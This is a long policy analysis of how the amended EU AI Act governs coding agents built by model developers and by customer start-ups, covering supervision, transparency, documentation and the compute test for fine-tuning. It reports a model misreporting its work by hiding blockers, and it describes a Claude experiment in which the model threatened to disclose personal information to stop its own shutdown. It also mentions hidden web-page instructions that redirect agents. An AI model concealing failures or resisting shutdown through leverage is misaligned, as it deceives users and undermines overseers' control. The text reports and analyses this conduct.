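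Changes to scaffolding are harder to classify. In September 2026, alongside GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the agent keep notes across context windows (the stretches of text a model can handle at once) and search earlier windows instead of relying only on a compressed version of them (InfoQ, 2026). Because the feature arrived with a new model, one assessment could cover both the model and the feature.

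If OpenAI later added the same feature to an agent running an older model, the agent might follow a plan for days instead of hours, even though OpenAI had not retrained or renamed the model. The Code lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities for providers to consider. The change therefore seems a good reason to test again, but a faster menu or a new colour scheme would not be.

The developer makes this judgement first, and the AI Office sees it only later, if at all. A developer that releases weekly product updates has an incentive to judge each one too small to matter, even if twenty of them together turn a cautious assistant into a largely unsupervised agent.

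### System cards and the agent inside them

Some of the evidence about developers' own agents is public. Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing how they tested the model and what they found. The card is separate from the Model Report that the Code requires them to send to the AI Office.

Despite the name, a system card is mostly about the model, but many of the tests now have the model act as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection and behaviour in realistic work environments. It also covers whether the model respects automatic review and warnings, what it tells the user when its search tool is broken, and whether it engages with messages from outside agents when it isn't meant to. In the section closest to a product test, which is about five pages long, OpenAI tries to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's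 deployment on internal Codex traffic.

Only a company with the user traffic can run this kind of test. OpenAI can study a new model on work that people have given to Codex, with Codex's tools and instructions, before any customer uses the model. The start-up can read the published results, but they describe another company's agent. The model may behave differently in the start-up's agent if that agent has wider permissions or its customers ask for different work.

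A system card doesn't certify Codex as a product either. Outside the high-risk chapter, the Act does not require OpenAI to draw up a technical file for Codex or show that it works well. OpenAI tests the model in Codex partly because of the Code's duties for models and partly, no doubt, because it has to sell Codex.

### How Article 75 moved these agents to the AI Office

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. Article 75(1), which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, makes an exception for systems whose provider also made the model. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the words that were added and deleted.

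The original text gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" by such systems, including all the powers of a market surveillance authority. It did not clearly exclude national authorities, so a French authority and the AI Office might both have investigated Codex. The amended text makes the AI Office "exclusively competent for the supervision and enforcement" of the Act's obligations for these systems.

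Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for this exclusive competence. The original paragraph was due to apply from the same day, so lawmakers replaced it before it applied.

The amendment also extended the rule to companies in the same undertaking, which roughly means the same corporate group. Under the old wording, an American parent that trained the model and an Irish subsidiary that provided the agent could have argued that no single provider had developed both. The new wording removes that argument. It also means that if the developer bought the start-up, supervision of the start-up's agent would presumably move from the national authorities to the AI Office, even if the agent itself did not change.

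In other respects the amendment narrowed the AI Office's role. The text from the Council of the European Union leaves four groups of systems out, even when one company made both parts:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, insofar as Article 74(6) covers them
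- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

According to Recital 31 of the Omnibus, national authorities should keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor. Recruitment is not one of the listed cases, so the AI Office would supervise a hiring agent built by the model's developer.

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the third group as systems that these bodies use, but the legal text refers to systems that they provide. If OpenAI sells Codex to a bank, the bank is only a user, so under the legal text the AI Office still supervises OpenAI. The exception would apply if the bank trained a model and built its own system for a purpose within Article 74(6).

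The AI Office can also supervise a customer's agent. Article 75(1) makes it the supervisor of every AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office would therefore supervise the start-up's agent if such a platform or search engine built it in, whoever made the model.

The paragraph doesn't settle how it applies to an agent that uses several models. A developer might use its own model for planning and a competitor's for reading screenshots, or it might let the retailer choose. The condition that "the model and the system" come from one provider is worded for a system with only one model. The AI Office could claim jurisdiction over the whole agent because its main model meets the condition, but a national authority could reasonably disagree.

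### The same suspicion about two agents

Suppose the retailer in Lyon asks both agents for a checkout page that fewer customers abandon, and the French authority suspects that both design pages that manipulate vulnerable shoppers in a way Article 5 bans. The same ban applies to both sellers, but the articles in Osborne Clarke's text show that the authority has to proceed quite differently with each.

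| | Developer's agent | Start-up's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the seller | AI Office | National authorities |
| Who supervises the retailer | French authority | French authority |
| What the French authority can do about the seller | Send the AI Office a reasoned request; the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether to act | Evaluate the agent and order the seller to correct or withdraw it, within 15 working days at most |
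| How the supervisor learns about the model | The AI Office already supervises the model | For a high-risk system, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant |
| Where the seller reports serious incidents in high-risk use | AI Office | National authority |

The start-up could face action sooner. If it ignores the order, the French authority can ban the agent from the French market and notify the other member states. For a banned practice, they have 30 days to object. If no one objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take appropriate steps in their own markets. The start-up may also have to deal with authorities in several countries at once, each with its own way of working.

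The developer deals with one supervisor, the AI Office, which can be slower to start. The AI Office has four months to decide whether to use its powers, and any investigation comes after that decision. But it can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, without waiting for a national request.

Once the AI Office acts, it can inspect business premises, order the developer to keep data and explain its system, and impose daily penalties until the developer cooperates. The developer can offer commitments, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent publishes a page, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case.

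The AI Office can also fine more kinds of breach at the Act's main rate of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For systems under national supervision, that rate applies to the provisions listed in Article 99(4). For systems the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus extends it to any applicable provision, "including those not listed". On this wording, the developer could be fined at that rate for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while the start-up's penalty for the same failure would depend on its country's law.

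The main benefit of having one supervisor may be that it can use what it learns about the agent when it supervises the model. Information that the AI Office collects about an agent may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include enforcing the rules on models. If the AI Office inspected Codex and found that GPT-6.2 hid its mistakes, it could presumably use that finding when checking whether OpenAI had met its duties as a model provider. A French authority that found the same thing in the start-up's agent would have no power over the model and would have to pass the matter on.

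Article 75(2) does require a national authority to work with the AI Office on evaluating a general-purpose AI system if users could directly use the system for at least one high-risk purpose and the authority thinks it breaks the Act. The start-up's agent might well be such a system. Still, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay intervention. Article 75(1) removes much of that problem for the seller of Codex. It doesn't help the start-up, and it leaves the retailer under a different supervisor from the company that sold it the agent.

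### A fix that OpenAI made in Codex

The release of GPT-6.2 is an example of what a company can do when it controls both the model and the agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in the system card.

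For example, the agent might edit the retailer's checkout page, find that it can't run the payment tests because a file is missing, and still report that the page is fixed. The retailer then publishes the page and learns from customers that nobody can pay by card. In most such cases the new code might work, but the retailer would still want to know that it was untested.

OpenAI reported that instructions added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Such instructions are part of the scaffolding. The software sends them to the model with the user's request, without changing the model's parameters. This makes the fix quicker and cheaper than more training, but the fix applies only in Codex, so the same model in another company's agent may still have the tendency.

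API customers normally write their own instructions, so the start-up may not have the fix that was added to Codex. OpenAI could insert similar wording into every API request or publish the text for customers to copy, but a fix described as an addition to Codex isn't evidence that it has done either. It would be prudent for the start-up to write its own instruction, then remove a file on purpose and see whether the agent mentions that it's missing.

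OpenAI could help through its published guide to writing prompts for GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that, according to the guide, Astra writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old prompts that ask for concise answers. An old instruction to be brief could plausibly make the omissions worse, since a brief report tends to leave out details like a missing file. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

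Article 53 entitles the start-up to information about the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to hide obstacles seems to count as a limitation, and OpenAI has publicly disclosed this tendency. But the article does not require OpenAI to share the instructions that made Codex more reliable.

The Code could require more if the omissions contributed to a systemic risk, though a missing file in a web shop falls far short of that. An agent that conceals what went wrong is harder to supervise, which is relevant to loss of control. If the omissions did contribute to such a risk, OpenAI could count the Codex instructions as a safeguard for Codex, but not for agents without them. For those agents, it would need to change the model, add a safeguard to the API or show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

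Codex can also improve through changes that customers don't automatically get. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it updated Codex's scaffolding, which it calls the "harness", to make computer use faster. It reported that tasks finished 1.9 times as fast as in the existing product with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure combines the new harness with a more efficient model, so it doesn't show how much speed a customer would gain by switching models but keeping its old scaffolding.

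### Whether integration is a burden or an advantage

On one reading, the Act is harder on a company that makes both the model and the agent. The start-up has only the duties for systems, while OpenAI must also assess the model, monitor it inside Codex and answer to a regulator that can use what it learns about the product to examine the model.

This reading is strongest for a company that trains a frontier model and sells only an agent, because the agent alone brings the company under Chapter V. It is much weaker for a company that already sells its model through an API, because most of the work would remain without the agent. The agent mainly adds monitoring of one product, some additional testing and a few system duties that the start-up also has.

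On the other reading, integration makes compliance easier. The developer has one regulator for the model and the agent, knows how the model was trained, and can choose whether to fix a problem in the model, on its servers or in the scaffolding. The start-up can usually change only the scaffolding, and it may learn about a problem on the day the model comes out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents amplify existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The Codex fix fits their argument, because OpenAI found the tendency, wrote the instructions and measured the improvement, while a customer had to discover how its own agent behaved.

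For coding agents in December 2026, the second reading seems more accurate. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the agent adds little to the developer's legal burden, while control over both the model and the agent is useful every day. The start-up lacks that control, but its freedom to switch models partly makes up for it. If it dislikes how GPT-6.2 reports its failures, it can use a competitor's model, whereas OpenAI can hardly put Claude inside Codex.

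Even a developer that controls both the model and the agent doesn't know everything about how the agent will behave with new users. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business in an office. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. Anthropic tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as chief executive, and the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. When journalists used the same system at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

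## An agent built by a customer on an unmodified model

The start-up in the running example knows its own software and customers well, but it can observe only the model's inputs and outputs. Its agent sends a request to the developer's servers, receives text or a function call in reply, carries out any call with its own tools and returns the result. The start-up built the agent's instructions, memory, browser controls and approval screens, and it sells the agent under its own brand. It has no copy of the model's parameters and has never changed them.

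### Why Article 55 does not apply to the start-up

The start-up is a system provider but not a model provider, because it rents an existing model instead of developing one. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, "placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, and the model's developer did that when it opened its API.

The start-up could even give the rented model a house name in the agent's settings menu. It still wouldn't have developed the model.

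Article 55 binds only providers of models with systemic risk, so it doesn't apply to the start-up, however capable its agent becomes. Even if the scaffolding lets the agent find security holes that the developer's own agent misses, the start-up has no duty to assess systemic risk. The Act classifies models as having systemic risk based on their training compute or a Commission decision, and it has no equivalent procedure for finished systems.

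Under the Act, a developer that makes its model better at hacking through further training might have to assess it again before release, but a start-up that achieves the same result by building better software around an unmodified model doesn't have to assess anything. Retraining the model can change the start-up's position. Adding instructions and tools doesn't, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

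### What the bans mean for an agent

If the agent is not high-risk, the start-up has to comply with Article 5 on banned practices, Article 50 on transparency and Article 4 on AI literacy. To keep the agent out of the high-risk category, the start-up has to describe and limit the product's purpose with some care.

The ban on manipulation is the most relevant one for an agent that writes web pages. It applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

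Suppose the retailer in Lyon asks its agent to reduce abandoned baskets, and the agent adds a countdown timer for an offer that never ends. The timer is deceptive, but a shopper who buys a lamp too quickly has probably not suffered significant harm. Consumer law is the more obvious remedy, and the AI Act leaves it intact. The result could be different on a lender's website, where an agent might discover that confusing wording persuades people in debt to borrow more.

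The ban could apply even if nobody at the start-up asked for that wording, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The start-up could argue that a technique the agent found by trial and error isn't "purposefully" manipulative, but the text doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed. An agent that tries many versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most is more exposed to this problem than a tool that drafts one version for a person to edit. The start-up can reduce the risk by instructing the agent not to use false urgency or hidden charges, and by showing the customer each change before it goes live.

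Article 5 prohibits untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, which a browsing agent could do by collecting photographs from thousands of websites. The ban appears to apply to sellers only if they supply a system for that specific purpose, but it applies to anyone who uses an AI system to do it. A customer who gives a general browsing agent this task would therefore break the ban, while the start-up normally would not. The ban on manipulation has no such limit for sellers.

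The new ban on non-consensual intimate images also requires work after the sale. The seller's safeguards must be able to correct misuse that the seller observes or others report. If the agent can edit photos, the start-up therefore needs a way for people to report misuse and a way to act on those reports.

### The lighter duty on AI literacy

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

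The duty covers the start-up's employees and others who operate the agent on its behalf, such as a contractor who answers support requests. It doesn't cover the retailer's staff, because the retailer, as a deployer, has the same duty towards them. Article 4 doesn't prescribe a syllabus, but the Commission must publish practical examples. For this product, useful training would explain which actions the agent can take without approval, how hidden text on a web page can redirect it, and how to stop a run that has gone wrong.

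### Telling people that an agent is acting

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives four conditions for this duty: the product must be an AI system, its design must allow a genuine two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and a human being must be on the other side. If the agent only queries a payment company's software, the duty does not apply because no human being is on the other side.

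According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission's guidelines require an agent that can interact with people to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This also applies when several agents work together. The start-up's software therefore needs to have the retailer's name and disclose it. An agent that introduces itself to a supplier only as the start-up's product discloses that it is artificial, but not that it is acting for the retailer.

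The provider often can't predict whom its agent will interact with. In that case, under the guidelines, the provider should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. For example, an agent filling in a contact form on a supplier's website should identify itself, because it can't tell whether a person or a program will read the message. Conventus Law, commenting on the draft guidelines, called this approach a meaningful expansion for agents that browse or contact people on their own.

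Disclosure isn't necessary where the interaction with AI is obvious, which for the Commission means that there is "almost no doubt left". Mishcon de Reya lists AI-powered code assistance as an obvious case, so the retailer's programmer, who typed the request into a coding tool, probably needs no notice. The exception doesn't cover an employee of the payment company who receives a polite email about a failed transaction.

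One prominent AI notice before the first interaction is usually enough, though the guidelines call for reminders in riskier situations, such as contact with vulnerable people. According to emailexpert, one example in the guidelines is an email from an agent to a person, which should have an AI notice at the top. According to DLA Piper (2026), a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a general banner saying that a website uses AI. A notice buried in the terms and conditions or a marking that only machines can read is also insufficient.

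### Marking what the agent writes

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Most of a coding agent's output falls outside this rule because the Commission excludes source code. Mishcon de Reya adds that the duty doesn't cover an agent's intermediate processing steps. The agent can repair the checkout page without marking the code, but if it also writes a new product description or creates a banner image, the exclusion doesn't cover that content.

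Some internal documents may also be exempt. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a narrow exemption covers strictly technical output that stays within a defined professional circle and has safeguards against outside sharing. A test report for the retailer's engineers might qualify, but a help page for shoppers would not.

Article 50's labeling rule is harder to apply to an agent's actions than to its writing. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, published before the final guidelines, warned that people could mistake an agent's likes and shares on social media for genuine human opinion. It was unclear whether Article 50 required labels for them. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final guidelines cover actions that lead to AI-generated content people can perceive. That includes a comment an agent writes, but probably not a like on its own, since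 it contains no generated text or image.

The start-up is responsible for marking the content, even though another developer's model generates it. It may need that developer's help, because a hidden statistical mark in text usually has to be added while the model generates the text, which happens on the developer's servers. The start-up could use the developer's marking service, if there is one, but it would still have to make sure that its own editing and formatting don't remove the mark.

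The Commission has approved a separate voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and the start-up can sign this one because it also covers system providers. Companies that don't sign may get more requests for information. No code covers the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, so providers choose their own measures in light of the guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but a national authority would probably start from them.

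### What no one has to do for the finished agent

Once it has met these duties, the start-up can sell the agent. For a product that isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to do the following at the level of the system:

- assess whether the agent, with its particular tools and permissions, creates systemic risk
- test the agent adversarially before sale, for instance with web pages that contain hidden instructions
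- show that it is accurate, robust or secure
- give a person the means to oversee it and stop it
- keep logs that would allow someone to reconstruct what it did

The developer has to evaluate its model with scaffolding similar to what it expects customers to use, so it may have tested something close to the customer's agent. But it tests for systemic risk and may never have seen the customer's product. There is nearly the same gap at system level when the developer builds its own agent.

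The gap is noticeable for coding agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity explicitly identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. But the standard implements Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. The start-up may follow it voluntarily, and a careful customer might ask for that in the contract.

Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive among the other laws that can apply to agents. If the agent leaks the retailer's customer records, data protection law matters far more than the start-up's current duties under the AI Act. But none of these laws requires the start-up to do an assessment like the one in Article 55.

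### What the documentation covers

To build a dependable agent, the start-up needs to know how the model behaves. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give system providers the information they need to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The European Commission says developers must supply this documentation without waiting for a request and keep it up to date.

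The table goes through the main items in Annex XII from the point of view of someone building an agent.

| Item | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Shows whether the developer expects people to build agents on the model | How long the model can work unsupervised before it goes wrong |
| Acceptable use policy | Shows which customers and tasks to refuse | Whether the developer will cut off an agent in the middle of a task |
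| Interaction with outside hardware and software | Explains how the model requests a tool | How often it picks the wrong tool or does more than the user asked |
| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Shows when the scaffolding must save notes or shorten the history | How reliability changes as a task gets longer |
| Instructions, infrastructure and tools for integration | Helps the start-up connect the model properly | Which instructions make the developer's own agent more reliable |
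| Type, origin and curation of data | Hints at weak spots, such as rare programming languages | Which habits the model picked up in training |

The list also includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, which are of little use to a company that accesses the model through an API. Most of the items help the start-up connect the model but are much less useful for predicting what it will do once connected.

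Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, thinks the Act's documentation duties closely match model cards, a standard format for describing models. Teichmann says a model card includes performance benchmarks, known risks and failure modes. The resemblance is weaker for an agent builder, because Annex XII has no separate item for any of these. Teichmann also observes that the arrangement depends heavily on how good and complete the developer's information is.

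The general standard in Article 53(1)(b) partly makes up for this, since Annex XII sets only a minimum. A developer that covered every item in the annex but omitted a known weakness, such as GPT-6.2's tendency to hide obstacles, could hardly claim to meet that standard.

The regulator often receives more revealing evidence about agents than customers do. The Code's Model Documentation Form, which developers can use to meet their documentation duties, marks each item as intended for customers, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office and publish summaries of it only "as necessary". A start-up that wants to know how the model behaved when given access to a command line may have to rely on what the developer chose to include in the model's system card.

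If the agent combines models from two companies, the start-up is entitled to documentation from both, but neither company has to explain how its model behaves when it takes instructions from the other company's model.

### Fourteen days for an answer

The Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) lets customers request more information about the model. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests and answer within a reasonable time, no later than 14 days after receiving the request unless the circumstances are exceptional. They may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information.

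The start-up might ask how often the model follows instructions hidden in a web page when it also has access to a command line. The question seems proper because it concerns a limitation of the model that matters for the product. Whether the developer must answer depends on how one reads the word "and" in Measure 1.2, which covers information necessary for a good understanding of the model and for compliance with the Act.

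If both conditions must hold, the start-up has a weak claim to the figure. An agent outside the high-risk category has few duties under the Act, and none concerns hidden instructions, so the developer could reply that the start-up doesn't need the figure to comply with anything. But the measure reads more naturally as naming two purposes, either of which can justify a request. A recital in the same chapter supports this reading, because it says customers need a good understanding of models both to integrate them into their products and to fulfil their obligations.

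Even on the generous reading, Measure 1.2 does not clearly require the developer to run a new test. If the developer has never tried the model with the start-up's combination of tools, it can say so.

Two weeks is also a long time for a company that updates its product every few days. Signatories must revise their documentation when a model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter doesn't require them to give customers notice before the change, so the start-up could find out from a failed run that the model now formats its function calls differently. It can protect itself by testing each new version and, where the API allows, staying on the old one in the meantime.

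The 14-day promise applies only to companies that signed this chapter. xAI did not, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency by other means, as the European Commission notes. A start-up that builds on xAI's Grok still has the right to information under Article 53, but there is no agreed deadline for receiving it.

### What the developer learns from the start-up

The start-up has to tell the model provider much less in return. For an agent that isn't high-risk, nothing in the AI Act or the Code obliges the start-up to disclose which tools it has added, who its customers are or how the agent fails.

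The developer can write such a duty into its API contract. Otherwise it has to rely on API traffic, where a run that falsely reports success looks the same as one that succeeded.

Teichmann describes logging as a two-way interface that helps deployers supervise a system and gives model makers feedback. This works best where logging is mandatory. The Act doesn't require logs for an ordinary coding agent, so the feedback depends on whether the start-up chooses to keep logs and share them.

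The start-up also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The developer sells a competing agent, and a detailed account of the start-up's scaffolding might help the developer improve it. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what the developer discloses in its model documentation, but the start-up would have to negotiate protection for information it volunteers.

On the other hand, a developer that knows about an integration has a stronger duty to test its next model with something similar. The start-up might therefore benefit from describing its set-up, because the developer would then do some of the start-up's testing. The start-up might also learn that the developer considers the set-up too dangerous and plans to restrict it. For most start-ups, briefly describing their tools and promptly reporting serious failures would probably be worth the commercial risk.

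### Complaining to the AI Office

If the model provider doesn't supply the information it owes, the start-up, as a downstream provider, has the right to lodge a complaint under Article 89(2) (text at ai-act-law.eu). The complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the start-up thinks the model provider broke them.

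The AI Office opened a complaints channel for downstream providers in the summer of 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complainant emails a signed form in any official EU language, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, and may include supporting evidence. The channel covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by model providers. Complaints about the developer's own agent as a product go through a different tool.

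Suppose the start-up emails a signatory about hidden instructions and gets no reply for two months. Missing the Code's deadline isn't in itself a breach of the Act, so a complaint should be based on Article 53(1)(b) and use the unanswered emails as evidence. The start-up could also complain under Article 55 that the signatory ignored agents in its risk assessment, but that would be harder to support because customers see at most a summary of the assessment.

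The complaint can't be anonymous. As PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out, the company accused can get access to the file when exercising its rights of defence, and the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it. A start-up that complains would be accusing the supplier its whole product depends on. Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't protect the start-up if the supplier responds by ending the contract.

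People with a professional connection to a model provider can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. This clearly includes the provider's own engineers, but it's less clear whether it includes a customer's engineers.

The right to complain is therefore most useful to a start-up that can switch models, or to a larger customer that the developer wants to keep. It may still have some effect on developers that never receive a complaint, because answering a technical question is much easier than explaining to the AI Office why they didn't answer it.

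### Why most of the work falls on the developer

A good argument for this arrangement is that if five hundred companies build agents on the same model, the developer can train it once to refuse requests for ransomware, and every agent benefits. For risks such as reproducing sensitive training data and generating prohibited content, Gardhouse and colleagues consider limits in the model more reliable than requiring every agent builder to add overlapping safeguards.

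Most of the five hundred customers could not do the work Article 55 requires, because they can't inspect or alter the model and few have specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Applying Article 55 to each of them would produce many superficial reports about the same model and might drive small companies out of the market.

Teichmann justifies the division more generally with four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A model's developer controls its architecture, training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee general risks, such as its use to write malware. For these reasons, the developer should do the work that concerns the model itself.

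The same principles weigh against the Act's treatment of tools and permissions. The start-up decides whether its agent holds the password to a live database, and it knows that shops will connect one. Teichmann argues that companies that adapt AI to a specific context should manage the resulting risks. Outside the high-risk category, the Act doesn't give the start-up a general duty to do so, which leaves the model developer to consider tools that it didn't choose and may not know about.

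An Anthropic experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues shows why the two kinds of control are hard to separate. Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails and told it to advance a broad goal. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The developer can try to train this tendency out of the model for every customer at once. But the threat also depended on access to private emails, and the company that builds an agent decides whether to grant that access.

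The start-up shouldn't rely on the model's training alone. Nannini and colleagues recommend using software outside the generative model to minimise an agent's privileges, so that the model can't override the limits. For the retailer in Lyon, that could mean a database account that can read orders but can't delete them. The account would prevent deletions even if the model misunderstood its instructions or followed a hidden command on a web page. The model's developer can't set up this account from its side of the API, and the AI Act doesn't require the start-up to do so for an agent that isn't high-risk.

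## An agent built on a model the customer has retrained

After a few months of sales, the start-up has records of thousands of checkout pages that its agent repaired or failed to repair. It could use them to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its parameters change. The agent would then contain a different model from the one the developer tested.

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that fine-tuning can make a company a model provider, even though Article 25, which turns some customers into providers, covers only high-risk systems. Otherwise, they argue, a company could use hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk, and nobody would have to assess the result.

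### The one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a "downstream modifier" as a company that modifies a general-purpose model but isn't the original provider or acting on its behalf. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

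The threshold is a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. If the threshold were a fixed number, a company modifying a large model would reach it with much less training data than a company modifying a small one.

No revised guidelines had appeared by early December 2026, and the European Commission's help desk gives the same test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

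The test doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the first large training run as work on the same model, even if the developer sells the result under a new name. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, a retrained version may still fall under the transitional period, which gives the developer until August 2027 to comply. A customer whose retraining of that model exceeds the test's threshold has made a new model, so it would presumably have to comply at once.

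A start-up that uploads its repair records to the developer's fine-tuning service may not count as the modifier. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this depends on the case, and control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The developer usually keeps that control with such a service.

### Working out the compute

Suppose the developer trained its model with 3×10^25 FLOP. The start-up becomes a model provider if it uses more than a third of that, 10^25 FLOP, to retrain the model. The table compares several options for the start-up, including retraining a much smaller model.

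| What the start-up does | Original training compute | Compute it adds | Share | Model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a browser, memory and instructions | 3×10^25 | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tunes the model | 3×10^25 | 2×10^24 | 6.7% | No |
| Retrains the model heavily | 3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 37% | Yes |
| Retrains a small model | 2×10^23 | 8×10^22 | 40% | Yes |

Even the fine-tuning in the second row is a large project. It would occupy 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 47 days at the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for that chip. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take the same chips almost eight months.

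Most fine-tuning uses far less compute. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model of 200 billion parameters on a billion tokens of repair records would take about 1.2×10^21 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the amount needed.

Companies often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for the successful attempts. This can use much more compute than training on finished examples. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to generate unpublished training data, including data the company later discards. If the start-up generates 100 attempts and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The start-up can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and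 the training of a separate model that scores the attempts. Its estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%.

The start-up may not know how much compute the developer used. Model providers have to document this for the authorities, but it isn't on the list of information for customers. If the start-up can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

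- about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, if it doesn't

In the example, the substitute line is a third of the real one. A start-up that added 5×10^24 FLOP would cross the substitute line but would be only halfway to the real one. It therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the figure. Because the figure determines whether the start-up has a model provider's duties, the start-up can plausibly argue that it needs the figure to comply with the Act.

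If the Commission raised the 10^25 compute threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, the substitute for such models would rise with it, while the ordinary one-third test would stay the same. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

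The guidelines are less clear about repeated fine-tuning. If the start-up adds 10^24 FLOP every month, each round uses only 3% of the original training compute, but after eleven months the total is more than a third. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle suggests adding the rounds together. Otherwise a company could avoid the test by splitting its training into small jobs.

The guidelines also leave a gap for models just below the threshold for systemic risk. If a customer adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8×10^24, the total of 1.05×10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk, but the customer has added only 31% of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg describe a draft of the guidelines that would have made this customer a provider because its training took the total across 10^25 for the first time. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines doesn't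 contain that rule, but the Commission could still treat the customer as a provider if it considered the change significant.

### Why scaffolding never crosses the line

Scaffolding adds no training compute. If the start-up gives its agent a command line, a year of memory and the passwords to a cloud account, the start-up's share in the table is still zero. Running fifty copies of the agent for a week takes a lot of computing power, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

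The broader test leads to the same result, because it concerns changes to the model's capabilities and the model inside the improved agent is still the one the developer supplied.

Compute starts to count when the start-up trains the model on what the agent did. Using the record of a successful repair to adjust the model's parameters is a modification, but saving the record and showing it to the model next time is scaffolding, even though the agent may improve by a similar amount either way.

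### What the customer owes after crossing it

The customer has the ordinary duties of a model provider only for its own changes. Its technical documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content cover only the data it added. A customer established outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The start-up would describe its repair records and how it trained on them, but it wouldn't have to reconstruct the developer's original dataset.

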